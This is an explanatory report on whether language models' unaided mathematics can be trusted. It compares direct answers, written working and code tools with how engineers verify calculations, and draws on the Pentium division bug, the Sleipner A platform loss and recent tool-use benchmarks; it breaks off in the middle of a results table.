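# Should AI models be trusted to do mathematics without tools?

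## Three ways a language model can do mathematics

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them for mathematics ranging from splitting a restaurant bill to checking the load on a beam. A model can write the answer itself, or it can pass the calculation to another program, as a person might use a calculator, and report the result. This report is about whether people should trust the answers a model produces itself.

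Engineers have long used calculators, solvers and simulation software instead of mental arithmetic when a result matters, and they check the output. Comparing language models with engineers is natural, partly because much of the work people hope to give the models is engineering. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager et al., 2026) points out that physics and engineering require large amounts of numerical data and long calculations, so a model that helps with such work needs a dependable way of getting numbers right. A model working in text may resemble an engineer doing mental arithmetic, an engineer with pencil and paper, or neither, depending on how it gets from a question to a number.

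### How a model produces a number

Before a model processes a question, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models and early versions of Meta's Llama give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest downloadable models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Anthropic's Claude models seem to work like the second group. Token counts for two of them, taken in September 2026 and reported in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), are consistent with grouping digits in threes from the left, so that 1256 would become 125 followed by 6.

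Tokenization also determines how many digits of an answer a model produces at a time. The model runs one computation, called a forward pass, for each token it produces, and must do all the work for that token within that pass. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) illustrates this with 347 + 231 = 578. A model with three-digit tokens must compute all of 578 in one pass. A model with one-digit tokens produces 5, then 7, then 8 in three passes, so it can use the 5 and the 7 when computing the 8.

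What happens at the end of a pass matters just as much here. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, take the process apart. The model gives a raw score, z, to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

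pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

Here pᵢ is the probability of token number i, n is the size of the vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. In their worked example, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Greedy decoding takes the top token every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so in this example it would choose a different token more than one time in three. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 87%, while raising the temperature to 2 reduces that probability to 45%. The chosen token is added to the text, and the cycle starts again for the next one.

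Hydari and Iqbal's four candidates are actions for a customer-service system, but a language model chooses digits by the same procedure. The draw doesn't check digits against the rules of arithmetic. If the model multiplies at all, it must do so earlier, in the computation that produces the scores.

### Direct answers, written working and tools

Take a multiplication that few people would attempt in their heads: 1,256 × 1,478, which is 1,856,368.

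In a direct answer, the model gives the result without writing out any working. If its tokens hold three digits, grouped from the left, the answer takes three passes, which produce 185, 636 and 8. The model produces the 185 before any partial product or carried digit has been written. A person multiplying on paper starts at the other end, with 6 × 8, and reaches the leading digits last. The model has to do the equivalent of that work in its internal numbers before it produces the first token, or at least enough of it to get the first three digits right.

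Written working, which researchers also call chain of thought, gives the model somewhere to put intermediate results. It might split 1,478 into 1,000 + 400 + 70 + 8 and write:

- 1,256 × 1,000 = 1,256,000
- 1,256 × 400 = 502,400
- 1,256 × 70 = 87,920
- 1,256 × 8 = 10,048

Adding these up gives 1,856,368. The model uses each line it has written to produce the next, so one hard step becomes several easier ones. But it still chooses the digits by the same process of scoring and drawing. A model that writes 87,820 on the third line will most likely carry the mistake into the total, as a person would. Most recent models can work this way at length. Language models trained to produce long written working before they answer are called reasoning models.

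In a tool-assisted answer, the model passes part of the problem to an external program and uses the result. The most common such program is a code interpreter, which runs code the model has written and returns the output. For the multiplication above, the code is a single line of Python, `1256 * 1478`. The interpreter returns 1856368, and the model puts that number into a sentence.

GitHub Next's *GPT-4 with Calc*, an early project using a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, sets out the steps. The model first writes code for the calculation, with instructions not to answer the question. An ordinary Python interpreter runs the code. The model then receives the question again, with the code and results, and writes the answer. The project's example asks how long something growing at 30% a year takes to double. A typical wrong answer from the model alone was 2.53 years. With the tool,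 the model wrote code to divide the logarithm of 2 by the logarithm of 1.3, and the interpreter returned 2.64.

In this arrangement, the model still has to recognise that the question calls for logarithms, write them correctly, and read the result correctly. If it sends the interpreter 1265 * 1478, with two digits swapped, the interpreter will give no error and return 1869670, the correct product of the wrong numbers. Newer systems often repeat this process several times. Hydari and Iqbal describe data-analysis agents (programs in which a model plans and takes actions as well as writing text) that write Python, run it, read the error message, revise the code and then summarise the outcome.

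"Unaided" will mean "with no external tool". It covers both direct answers and written working, which differ enough to be worth distinguishing each time.

A user cannot always tell from the reply which method a model used. A reasoning model may produce pages of working that the user never sees and then display only a number, which looks just like a direct answer. Tool use can be hidden in the same way. To measure unaided arithmetic, Kreitner and colleagues told models to return only the answer, show no steps, and not use a calculator, Python or Wolfram Alpha. They acknowledged that they could not guarantee that models running on a company's own servers followed these instructions. The working they could see looked like calculation by hand, and the answers were often wrong, which suggests but does not prove that no calculator was involved.

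### Calculation, symbolic manipulation and proof

"Mathematics" covers several activities, and the multiplication above is only one of them.

Numerical calculation turns particular numbers into another particular number. The result is sometimes exact, as with 1,856,368, but often an approximation, as when a program gives the square root of 2 as 1.41421356.

Symbolic manipulation transforms expressions that contain letters, using rules that hold whatever the letters stand for. For example, a × b equals the square of (a + b)/2 minus the square of (a − b)/2. With a = 1,478 and b = 1,256, this rule turns the multiplication into 1,367² − 111², or 1,868,689 − 12,321, which is again 1,856,368. Programs that specialise in symbolic manipulation, such as Mathematica and Maple, are called computer algebra systems. They can also calculate with very large whole numbers without rounding.

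A proof is an argument that a statement holds in every case it covers. For example, 1,256 and 1,478 are both even, and their product is divisible by 4, as is the product of any two even numbers. Checking a million pairs would not prove this general claim. Writing the numbers as 2m and 2n does, because their product is 4mn. The tool for this kind of work is a proof assistant, such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, a notation strict enough for a computer to follow. The check gives a reason to trust the proof that does not depend on who or what wrote it.

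Research mathematics mixes all of this. Durán, Pérez and Varona (2013) describe a typical case in *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems*. They had some unproved conjectures about determinants (a determinant is a single number computed from a square table of numbers), so they used Mathematica to compute many determinants and look for a negative one. A single negative value would have disproved a conjecture, but positive values could not have proved it, however many they found.

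Ability in one of these activities is weak evidence of ability in the others. A model may find the idea behind a proof, which may need little arithmetic, and still get a digit wrong in a long product. It may choose the right formula for a doubling time but be unable to evaluate it. GitHub Next based its method on a similar gap, having found that the models of the day were weak at numerical calculation but good at writing code for it. Conversely, a program that multiplies perfectly cannot work out what to prove. A claim that a model is "good at maths" should therefore specify which kind of maths and which of the three ways of working it refers to.

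### Determinism, correctness and reliability

People probably trust a calculator partly because it is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Correctness means that the output is true, and a program can easily be deterministic without being correct.

A program that stores whole numbers in 16 bits, or binary digits, can represent only 65,536 different values, so the product 1,856,368 does not fit. If the program simply drops the excess, it subtracts 65,536 as many times as it can, in this case 28, and returns what is left, 21,360. It gives the same wrong answer every time. The *Data types* documentation for NumPy, a popular Python library for numerical work, warns users about this behaviour. When the result has to fit in 32 bits, the library gives 100 to the ninth power as −1,486,618,624 instead of 1 followed by eighteen zeros. The one-line multiplication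 in the previous example was safe because Python's own whole numbers grow to whatever size they need. The answer therefore depends on a storage setting that the person reading it may never see.

Some deterministic errors are deliberate. Excel wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year because an older spreadsheet program did. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that the error remains because correcting it would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day.

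Conventional software can also give different answers to the same problem. Durán and colleagues found that Mathematica gave two different values for the determinant of the same matrix of large integers when they asked twice. In the example they printed, both values had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large. In *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems*, a thread on the user forum of Mathematica's maker, Wolfram, Daniel Lichtblau explained that a typing error in the code had been hiding a deeper problem, and that version 10.0.2 fixed the fault. He also agreed with the mathematicians that users of sophisticated mathematical software should be aware that it can return wrong results.

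Language models can also be deterministic. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the same question may still get different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, traces this mainly to the way servers group requests from different users. The size of the group changes the order in which the computer adds up long lists of rounded numbers, which can change the sum. The lab rewrote the relevant routines so that group size no longer mattered and, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts, got identical output from a Qwen model 1,000 times in a row. So determinism does not separate calculators from language models. Hydari and Iqbal note that determinism "is not the same thing as quality". If a deterministic model answers that the product is 1,856,468, it will give that answer every time, whether or not it is correct.

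Reliability is the broadest of the three ideas. Engineers call a system reliable if it performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this definition to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They argue that an average test score measures only what a system is capable of. They also consider a system's behaviour reliable when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the question to a person.

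Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into parts taken from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields. They ask whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with rephrased questions, whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and how bad the consequences are when it fails. They measure consistency across runs of each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A system that gets a product right half the time scores 0. One that always gets it right scores 1, but so does one that always gets it wrong, including the 16-bit program above. Consistency is still useful. If two models each get 95 products in 100 right, but one fails whenever the numbers have more than six digits and the other fails at random, only users of the first can tell when they need a calculator.

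Here, trusting a result means acting on it without redoing it. Rabanser and colleagues describe a user's options as "act, verify, or defer", and trust is the first of these. Durán and two colleagues trusted Mathematica in this sense. They took its counterexamples as real until one of the three researchers, who happened to use Maple, found that they were false.

Trust in this sense depends on how the answer will be used. A figure of 1,856,368 from a model's direct answer may be good enough for a rough budget but not for an invoice. How the model worked also affects what a person is trusting. Someone who acts on a tool-assisted answer relies on the model to set up the right calculation and copy the result, and on the program to do the arithmetic. With an unaided answer, they rely on the model for the arithmetic too. A reader can trust an answer and still check that it is close to 1,250 × 1,500,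 or 1,875,000, because this doesn't redo the original multiplication.

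## How engineers calculate and why they trust the result

Engineers avoid mental arithmetic for important results mainly because people get sums wrong. Some of the most widely quoted figures for how often this happens come from nuclear safety, where analysts needed to know how likely a person was to make a mistake as well as how likely a pump was to fail.

### How often people get sums wrong

The Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the risk of serious accidents at American nuclear power plants, includes error rates for people as well as failure rates for hardware. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) puts the chance of an error in simple arithmetic at about 3 in 100 for someone who is not under unusual stress or in a hurry, and who looks over their work but does not redo it on another piece of paper. When dangerous events follow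 one another quickly, the study puts the general error rate at 20 to 30 in 100.

These numbers are rough. The study needed results only to within about a factor of ten, and many figures of this kind are estimates by experienced managers rather than counts of actual mistakes. Publications also reuse them. Patient Safety Solutions' *Medication Dosage Miscalculations* (2020) gives the same 0.03 for simple arithmetic and quotes a range of 0.01 to 0.03 from another author. The figures may agree only because they come from the same few sources.

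Tests of people doing calculations give a similar picture. Stewart (1992), in *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, used a survey of engineering undergraduates that put the error rate at 1.28% for a calculation with one step, meaning a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Differences of up to 2.5% from the right answer counted as rounding, so the 1.28% consists of larger errors, including misplaced decimal points. The rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of steps, reaching about 7.7% for six. Real engineering calculations are often much longer. If every step has the same chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

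1 − (1 − 0.0128)ⁿ

This gives 7.4% for six steps, close to Stewart's figure, and just under half for 50.

Some people make far more errors than others. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, expanded the reactor study's work on human error into a guide for analysts. In a later edition, they suggested that most skilled people have similarly low error rates, while a few err much more often. Stewart adopted this pattern and assumed that the error rate at the 90th percentile was nine times the rate at the 10th, or about 27 errors per 1,000 one-step calculations compared with about 3.

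Calculations can go wrong at steps other than arithmetic. Stewart put the error rate for looking up a value in a table at 1.26%, about the same as for a one-step sum, and professional engineers misread a design chart about 2% of the time. Industrial inspections of computer programs have found errors in roughly 2% to 4% of lines of code. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, argues that people who study spreadsheet errors should pay attention to such findings from other fields, because the same human failings are probably responsible. Many of these errors can happen even with a calculator. In laboratory tests, people typing numbers on a keypad got about 3.5% of them wrong without noticing.

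Mental arithmetic is also limited by working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. Most modern estimates put its capacity at only three to five items, though practice lets people pack several digits into one item. To multiply 1,256 by 1,478 in their head, a person has to remember both numbers and a running total while working out the next partial product. Forgetting one digit makes the answer wrong. Writing the numbers down means the person doesn't have to remember them, but they still have to do each small calculation and copy each line correctly.

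### From printed tables to simulation software

For a long time, the main remedy was to have somebody else do the arithmetic in advance. In *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?*, Boykis (2024) recounts how France's revolutionary government, after adopting the metric system, hired human computers to calculate large tables of logarithms. The government eventually dropped the project, but it inspired Charles Babbage's work on calculating machines. Such tables were useful because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. To multiply two numbers, a user looks up their logarithms, adds them, and finds the number whose logarithm is the sum.

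A mistake in a printed table could end up in the work of everyone who used it, so some table makers had two people calculate the same entries separately. Britain's *Nautical Almanac*, which sailors used to find their position, worked this way from the 1760s, with a third person comparing the two sets of results. The method depended on the two people working independently, and Nevil Maskelyne, who ran the almanac, dismissed two people after discovering that they had copied from each other.

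Engineers relied on slide rules, which put logarithms on sliding scales, until pocket calculators took over in the 1970s. A slide rule gives about three significant figures and doesn't show where the decimal point goes. For 1,256 × 1,478 it reads roughly 1.86, and the user has to know that the answer is near two million rather than two hundred thousand. Users therefore had to make a rough estimate of every answer. Calculators give more digits and place the decimal point, so the estimate became optional.

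The most common simulation software in structural engineering uses the finite element method, which divides a structure into thousands of small pieces, applies approximate equations to each, and solves all the equations together. Nobody could do this by hand for a large structure. Engineers can no longer follow the working line by line, as they could with a page of sums, so they need other reasons to believe the result.

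### What the trust rests on

Engineers can test a program by giving it a problem with a known answer. Textbooks have exact formulas for how far a simple beam bends under a load, so if a program gives a different figure, either the program is faulty or the user has set up the problem badly. NAFEMS (2016), an international association for engineering simulation, published a harder test based on a small part of the Sleipner A platform, which sank in 1991. Engineers take the basic model provided and divide it into smaller and smaller elements. The results should level off as the elements shrink, and if they keep changing, the original elements were too large.

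Passing tests like these is part of verification, which means showing that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation means showing that the equations describe the real object well enough for the purpose, which requires measurements from real structures or physical tests. A program can pass verification and still give a dangerous answer if its equations leave out something important.

Some industries have formal rules about how much evidence engineers need before they rely on a tool. In civil aviation, companies that write airborne software must qualify a tool if they use it to replace or shorten a required step and do not check its output. They need stronger evidence for a tool that could put an error into the aircraft's software than for one that could only fail to find an error. Under the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, developers must similarly consider whether a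 faulty tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely they would be to catch it. Both sets of rules require less evidence about a tool if people check its output thoroughly.

Engineers also compare results with what they expect. Stewart estimated how much this helps by simulating the design of a concrete beam, an 11-step task with calculations, tables and a chart. The simulation repeated the design many times, adding random errors at rates like those above. When the simulated designer reworked any result that looked unreasonable, the average number of errors per design fell by almost three-quarters, from 0.285 to 0.076.

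The benefit was uneven, however. Errors in the six-step calculation fell by 93%, but errors in looking up tables fell by only 30%. A slip in a calculation can produce a wildly wrong number, whereas someone who misreads a table usually gets a neighbouring value, which looks just as plausible. The simulation also gave the designer an unrealistic advantage, because it assumed they would reject any beam whose depth was more than 50% away from the correct depth. Real designers don't know the correct depth, so they have to judge what is reasonable from experience or a separate calculation.

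A second person can catch some of the mistakes the first one misses. Structure magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2006) reports on interviews in which engineers described 87 mistakes and how they were found. In 39 cases, one engineer found the mistake in another's work. Fourteen mistakes were found only in the field, by which time they are usually expensive to fix.

The reactor study estimates that an inspector has a 1 in 10 chance of missing someone else's mistake. At the study's rate of 30 arithmetic errors per 1,000 calculations, inspection would leave 3 undetected, but only if the two people fail independently. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission treated several mistakes by one operator as linked, and assumed that someone who set one of two closely connected valves wrongly would almost certainly set the other wrongly too. Similarly, a reviewer who starts from the same misread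 drawing as the designer will probably agree with the wrong answer.

Finally, someone is accountable for the result. In the United States, a licensed engineer signs and seals the plans for many kinds of structure and can lose the licence for negligent work. That gives a person with the right training a strong reason to check the numbers.

### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes how he found the error. He had written a program to count prime numbers and add up the reciprocals (one divided by the number) of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. To check its results, the program recalculated some values that other mathematicians had already published, and it computed the reciprocals in two ways, once with the processor's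 own division circuit and once with much slower software that gave more decimal places.

In June 1994 the program's count of the primes up to 20 trillion did not match the published figure. Nicely spent the summer looking for mistakes in the program and found a fault in the compiler, the software that turned the code into machine instructions, but fixing it did not solve the problem. In October, sums from the Pentium differed from those of an older 486 computer, and Nicely traced the difference to a single division, 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441. Another Pentium gave the same wrong result, and so did one on display in an office supply shop.

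The Pentium's method of division is a little like long division on paper. To save time, it looks up each digit of the answer in a table stored on the chip, using the first few digits of the remainder and of the divisor. In the faulty chips, five cells of that table were wrongly blank. *The Pentium Problem* quotes Intel's explanation that a script for loading the table had left out a few entries, but also mentions claims that someone had produced a faulty proof that the chip would never need them. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis based on the chip's circuitry, disputes Intel's explanation and traces the fault to a mathematical mistake in defining the table.

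In the worst known case, a faulty Pentium gave 1.33374 for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, when the correct answer begins 1.33382. The error is about 0.006% of the true value. A rough estimate would never catch an error that small, but multiplying the chip's full answer by 3,145,727 would, because the product is 256 less than 4,195,835.

How much the bug mattered depended on which numbers people divided. Intel estimated that it affected one in 8.77 billion random divisions and that an average user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with Pentium chips, replied that the numbers in real spreadsheets are far from random. It estimated that 100,000 people doing 15 minutes of calculation a day would produce about 4,000 errors daily, or one per person every 25 days. Edelman (1997), who worked out the mathematics of the bug in detail, thought that evaluating the risk might well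 be impossible.

Nicely found Intel's estimate more realistic, though a bit optimistic. About a million people had used Pentiums for more than a year without reporting the error. Nicely's workplace had two computers with faulty chips, and nobody there ever claimed a reward for finding a natural example of the error on them. Many customers were angry anyway. Intel eventually offered to replace every chip and took a charge of $475 million.

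A faulty Pentium gave the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the calculation was useless as a check. Comparing the result with published values, a different method and a different chip exposed the error. But the consistency helped once people knew about the bug. Because the error arose only with certain patterns of digits in the divisor, programmers could look for those patterns and multiply both numbers by 15/16 before dividing, which leaves the answer unchanged but avoids the blank cells in the chip's lookup table. Thomas Nicely, who had discovered the bug, could also test the replacement chips on billions of risky divisions, and found no errors.

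When a calculation could affect someone's life, Nicely advised doing it in two entirely different ways and comparing the results. He added that the chip was among the least likely sources of error, and that software was at least a thousand times more likely to be at fault.

### The Sleipner A platform

The trouble at Sleipner A, a gas platform built for the North Sea, was in how engineers had represented the structure, not in a faulty chip. The platform's concrete base was 110 metres high and had 24 hollow cells. The small triangular gaps between the cells, called tricells, filled with seawater when the base was low in the water, so their walls had to withstand great pressure. On 23 August 1991, workers were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord to prepare for attaching the deck. A tricell wall broke when the base was about five metres short of the planned depth. Water came in faster than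 the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and was crushed.

The firm responsible for the design hired two University of Toronto professors to study the failure. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) compares the pressure that broke the wall with the pressure it should have withstood. The paper gives pressures as a head of water, the height of water that would produce them.

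| Pressure on the tricell wall | Head of water |
|---|---|
| At which the wall broke | about 65 m |
| Which it should have resisted safely | 70 m |
| Which it should have resisted with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 m |
| At which the design code's method predicted failure | 120 m |
| At which the Toronto model predicted failure, after the event | 62 m |

Two errors led the designers to leave out steel reinforcement that the wall needed. The finite element analysis underestimated the shear at the ends of the wall, the force that tends to make one part of the concrete slide past the next. After the accident, investigators put the underestimate at 47%. The method for calculating the wall's strength, from the Norwegian concrete code of 1977, also overestimated how much shear the wall could take. Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall could have withstood another 20 metres of water if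 the designers had either continued one type of reinforcement further up the wall or made some of the bars half a metre longer.

Other investigations agreed on the main cause. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* reports that Statoil, the platform's owner, blamed errors in the overall analysis, which had divided the structure into 23,000 elements. Statoil also blamed badly planned reinforcement and the lack of a separate design for the tricell joints. According to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the builder's own inquiry commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the causes.

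The designers' programs checked several thousand places on the structure under several hundred combinations of loads and identified the critical ones, which engineers could then check by hand. But because of the two errors, the ends of the tricell walls weren't on the list. The manual check was not independent of the analysis it was supposed to test, because that analysis chose which places to check. The project's expensive quality-assurance procedures missed the errors too. In other respects, the design was so precise that it specified outer walls 490 millimetres thick instead of 500.

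The loss came to about $700 million. Correcting the software would have taken a long time, and every day without the platform cost perhaps $1 million in lost gas production, so the engineers designed the replacement by hand, with methods from the slide-rule era. By the time new computer results arrived, they had finished the design and builders had built most of the structure. The new base received its deck in April 1993. Collins and colleagues concluded that simple hand calculations can always provide most of the important design figures, and that engineers should always do them. Such a calculation could have revealed the underestimated force, but not necessarily the overestimated strength, since an engineer with a slide rule could have used the same flawed method from the design code.

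Ivar (1997), writing for SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that advised Statoil's investigation, recommended that teaching put more emphasis on basic structural mechanics and that commercial software give automatic warnings when there is a risk of error. Analysis software has had problems since then. According to Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Investigation report Johan Castberg project*, the regulator learned in 2020 of errors in the program for calculating metal fatigue in a floating oil production vessel, and engineers had to redo much of the analysis.

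### What engineers still do themselves

Stewart distinguishes slips, such as an unintended calculation error, from mistakes, which come from a deliberate choice, such as using the wrong combination of loads. Tools are good at preventing arithmetic slips. The engineer still makes the deliberate choices, and poor ones can have serious consequences. Stewart cites reviews that attribute up to 75% of structural failures to human error, including errors in design, construction and use.

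One of these choices is how to represent the problem. A finite element program can analyse a model in great detail, but an engineer has to decide which parts to include, how finely to divide them and which joints need their own analysis. At Sleipner, the engineers had to decide whether the tricell joints could share a design with the walls between the cells.

Engineers also choose the inputs. Stewart's beam had to carry a live load of 3.0 kilopascals, or roughly 300 kilograms on each square metre of floor. Live load is the weight of people, furniture and other things that come and go, so the figure depends on how the building will be used. If someone enters the load for an office and the owner fills the floor with bookshelves, the beam may be too weak even if every later calculation is correct.

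Engineers also judge a result against the range of answers they are prepared to believe. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016) points out that they can often predict from experience where the critical parts of a structure will be. A simple estimate can help set the range, as it can for the Sleipner tricell. A 65-metre head of water presses on each square metre of wall with about 65 tonnes. If the wall is four metres wide, a strip one metre high carries about 260 tonnes. The strip is symmetric, so each end must support half of that, or 130 tonnes. An analysis that was 47% too low would give about 69 tonnes.

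An engineer can do this sum mentally, and a rough answer is enough. An estimate of 110 or 150 tonnes would have shown that something was wrong.

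## The case for leaving calculation to tools

Supporters of tool use want language models to work as engineers do with simulation software, setting up the problem and leaving the arithmetic to a program. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) describes models that use ordinary language for planning, intuition and understanding context, and code for exact calculation, long searches and systematic checks.

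The case for tools holds even if models are good at arithmetic. Engineers who are quick at mental arithmetic still use a calculator, because it takes almost no effort and removes one source of error. A program is also easier to check than a bare number. Anyone who sees the line `1256 * 1478` can tell whether it is the right multiplication, which they could not tell from the answer 1,856,368 alone. For this reason, GitHub Next suggested showing users the code and its results, which they could audit and keep as a record.

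In the project's early tests, giving GPT-4 an interpreter cut its share of wrong answers on 153 plain calculations from half to none. The interpreter helped less on 2,303 word puzzles, where the model also had to work out what to calculate, reducing the number of wrong answers from 253 to 145.

### What code can reach within a limited amount of text

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give a formal argument for tools in two parts.

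The first part uses a hypothetical black box that answers every question with a random string of m binary digits, always giving the same string for the same question. A model that can consult the box always gets the string right, while a model without access has to guess, with a 2⁻ᵐ chance of success, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷ for 256 digits. Lin and Xu count an answer as within a model's reach only if the model produces it with at least some minimum probability, so for large enough m the answer is within reach only of the model that can consult the box.

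This is sound, though it has little bearing on arithmetic. Nobody can work out what is in a random box, but the rules of multiplication are public and a model can follow them in text.

The second part matters more. Every model has a limit, B, on how many tokens it can read and write while solving a problem. Suppose the method is to check every whole number from 1 to N. In text, the model must write something about each number, so if a check takes c tokens, the whole job takes at least c × N. In code, the job is a loop of a few dozen tokens, whatever N is. The text method therefore runs out of room when

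N > B/c

Lin and Xu allowed 16,384 tokens in their experiments. If each check takes ten tokens, a model working in text could check about 1,600 numbers within that budget, while a loop in code can easily check ten million. A larger budget would let the model check more numbers, but it would still limit how many.

The theorem is about methods, though, and a problem may have more than one. A program can add the whole numbers from 1 to 10 million with a loop, but a model that knows the formula N(N + 1)/2 can get 50,000,005,000,000 in a line or two of working. Lin and Xu treat two solutions as equivalent only if they use the same basic algorithm, so the formula does not contradict their result. Still, such shortcuts mean that code has its clearest advantage on problems where none is known.

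The numbers also have to get into the program. Lin and Xu give an example of 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns, which a numerical library can solve with one line of code. But those equations have a million coefficients, and if the user types them into the question, they use up the token budget whether or not the model has a tool. The tool has an advantage when the coefficients are in a file or follow a rule that the program can apply.

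Finally, the proof assumes that a model with a tool can do anything it could do without one, because it can ignore the tool. The model could still write the same answers, but it may not perform as well. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offered Python to a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The offer alone disturbed the model's reasoning, lowering its accuracy on a set of hard competition problems from 66% to 58% even though it made almost no use of the interpreter.

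Lin and Xu's experiments suggest that tools extend what a model can solve once it has learned to use them. They trained Qwen3-8B, a relatively small model, to use Python and compared it with the original model working in text. Each model had 256 attempts at each of 512 very difficult competition problems. For 15.4% of the problems, only the model with Python found a solution, while for 1.8% only the original did. Some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from Python. One success in 256 attempts also shows only that the model can reach a solution, and a user would still need some way to tell it from the failures.

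### Running the code, and exploring with it

Writing a program makes a model set out its method precisely, which might help even if the program is never run. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning*, separated the effect of writing a program from that of running it. They gave six models 1,113 problems of 40 kinds, including arithmetic, sorting and problems about networks. Each model reasoned in ordinary language, then wrote a program and worked through it in text. An interpreter ran the same program.

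| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 17.2% |
| Writing a program and working through it in text | 17.4% |
| Writing the same program and running it | 48.8% |

Almost all of the gain came from running the program. Even when a program gave the right answer when run, the models got a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time by working through it themselves. A model got the right answer in text and the interpreter did not in only 1.6% of the total. Most of the models were small or are now old, but Tong and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in a smaller test of stronger reasoning models. Running the programs still left slightly more than half the problems unsolved, because many of the programs were wrong.

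*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast. After two models had solved a step with code, the researchers left the program and its output in view but told the models they could not run anything else. Both then scored below 1%, and extra chances to revise their answers did not help.

Models often use a code interpreter for more than calculation. Lin and Xu describe a model that worked out a candidate value, √3, from a simple case of a problem, used code to test it in other cases, and turned to an algebraic proof once it passed. In another example, the model reduced a geometry problem to an equation and wrote a program to search for every pair of whole numbers that solved it. Lin and Xu also graded the competition problems by how well each one suits a standard algorithm. In the most abstract group, the model still solved about 9 percentage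 points more problems with Python than without it.

Cheng and colleagues found the same habit in Qwen3 models that they trained to switch between text and code. In the problems that their 30-billion-parameter model solved, the code's main purpose was more often to find a pattern in small cases or search through possibilities than to do exact arithmetic, according to labels from another model, Gemini 3 Flash. On five sets of competition problems, the Qwen3 model averaged 72.8% without Python and 81.9% with it.

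This makes an interpreter look more like simulation software than a calculator. An engineer may simulate ten wall thicknesses before choosing one, which nobody would do by hand. But competition problems tend to have neat numbers and hidden patterns, while an engineer sizing a beam has a formula and awkward numbers, so the balance between exploration and arithmetic may be quite different.

How well a model explores also depends on what it does with the results. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) found that the models that did best with an interpreter more often checked intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. Weaker models were just as likely to split a problem into smaller parts.

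### One hundred engineering equations

*Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations* (Kodathala and Vunnam, January 2026) tested the case for tools on 100 engineering problems. Most lead to equations that nobody can rearrange to isolate the unknown, because it appears both inside and outside a function such as an exponential or a sine. Engineers solve these by starting with a guess and improving it.

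Six models took part: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each one answered every problem in two ways. In the direct condition, the prompt told the model to give the numerical answer, to three significant figures. In the other condition, the model wrote the equation and a starting guess, and a separate program solved it with the Newton–Raphson method. This method repeatedly replaces a guess x with

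x − f(x)/f′(x)

where f(x) is the expression that should equal zero and f′(x) is its slope. Near the solution, each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

Kodathala and Vunnam scored each answer by its relative error, the size of the error divided by the size of the true value. Averaged over the six models, the mean relative error was 1.00 for direct answers and 0.26 with the solver, and every model improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest error on direct answers (1.24) and the lowest with the solver (0.23), which suggests that writing down the right equation and calculating the answer are different skills.

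A mean error of 1.00 is as bad as the score from answering zero to every question, since zero is always wrong by 100% of the true value. The results for each field show where this average comes from.

| Field | Unknown | Problems | Direct error | Error with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
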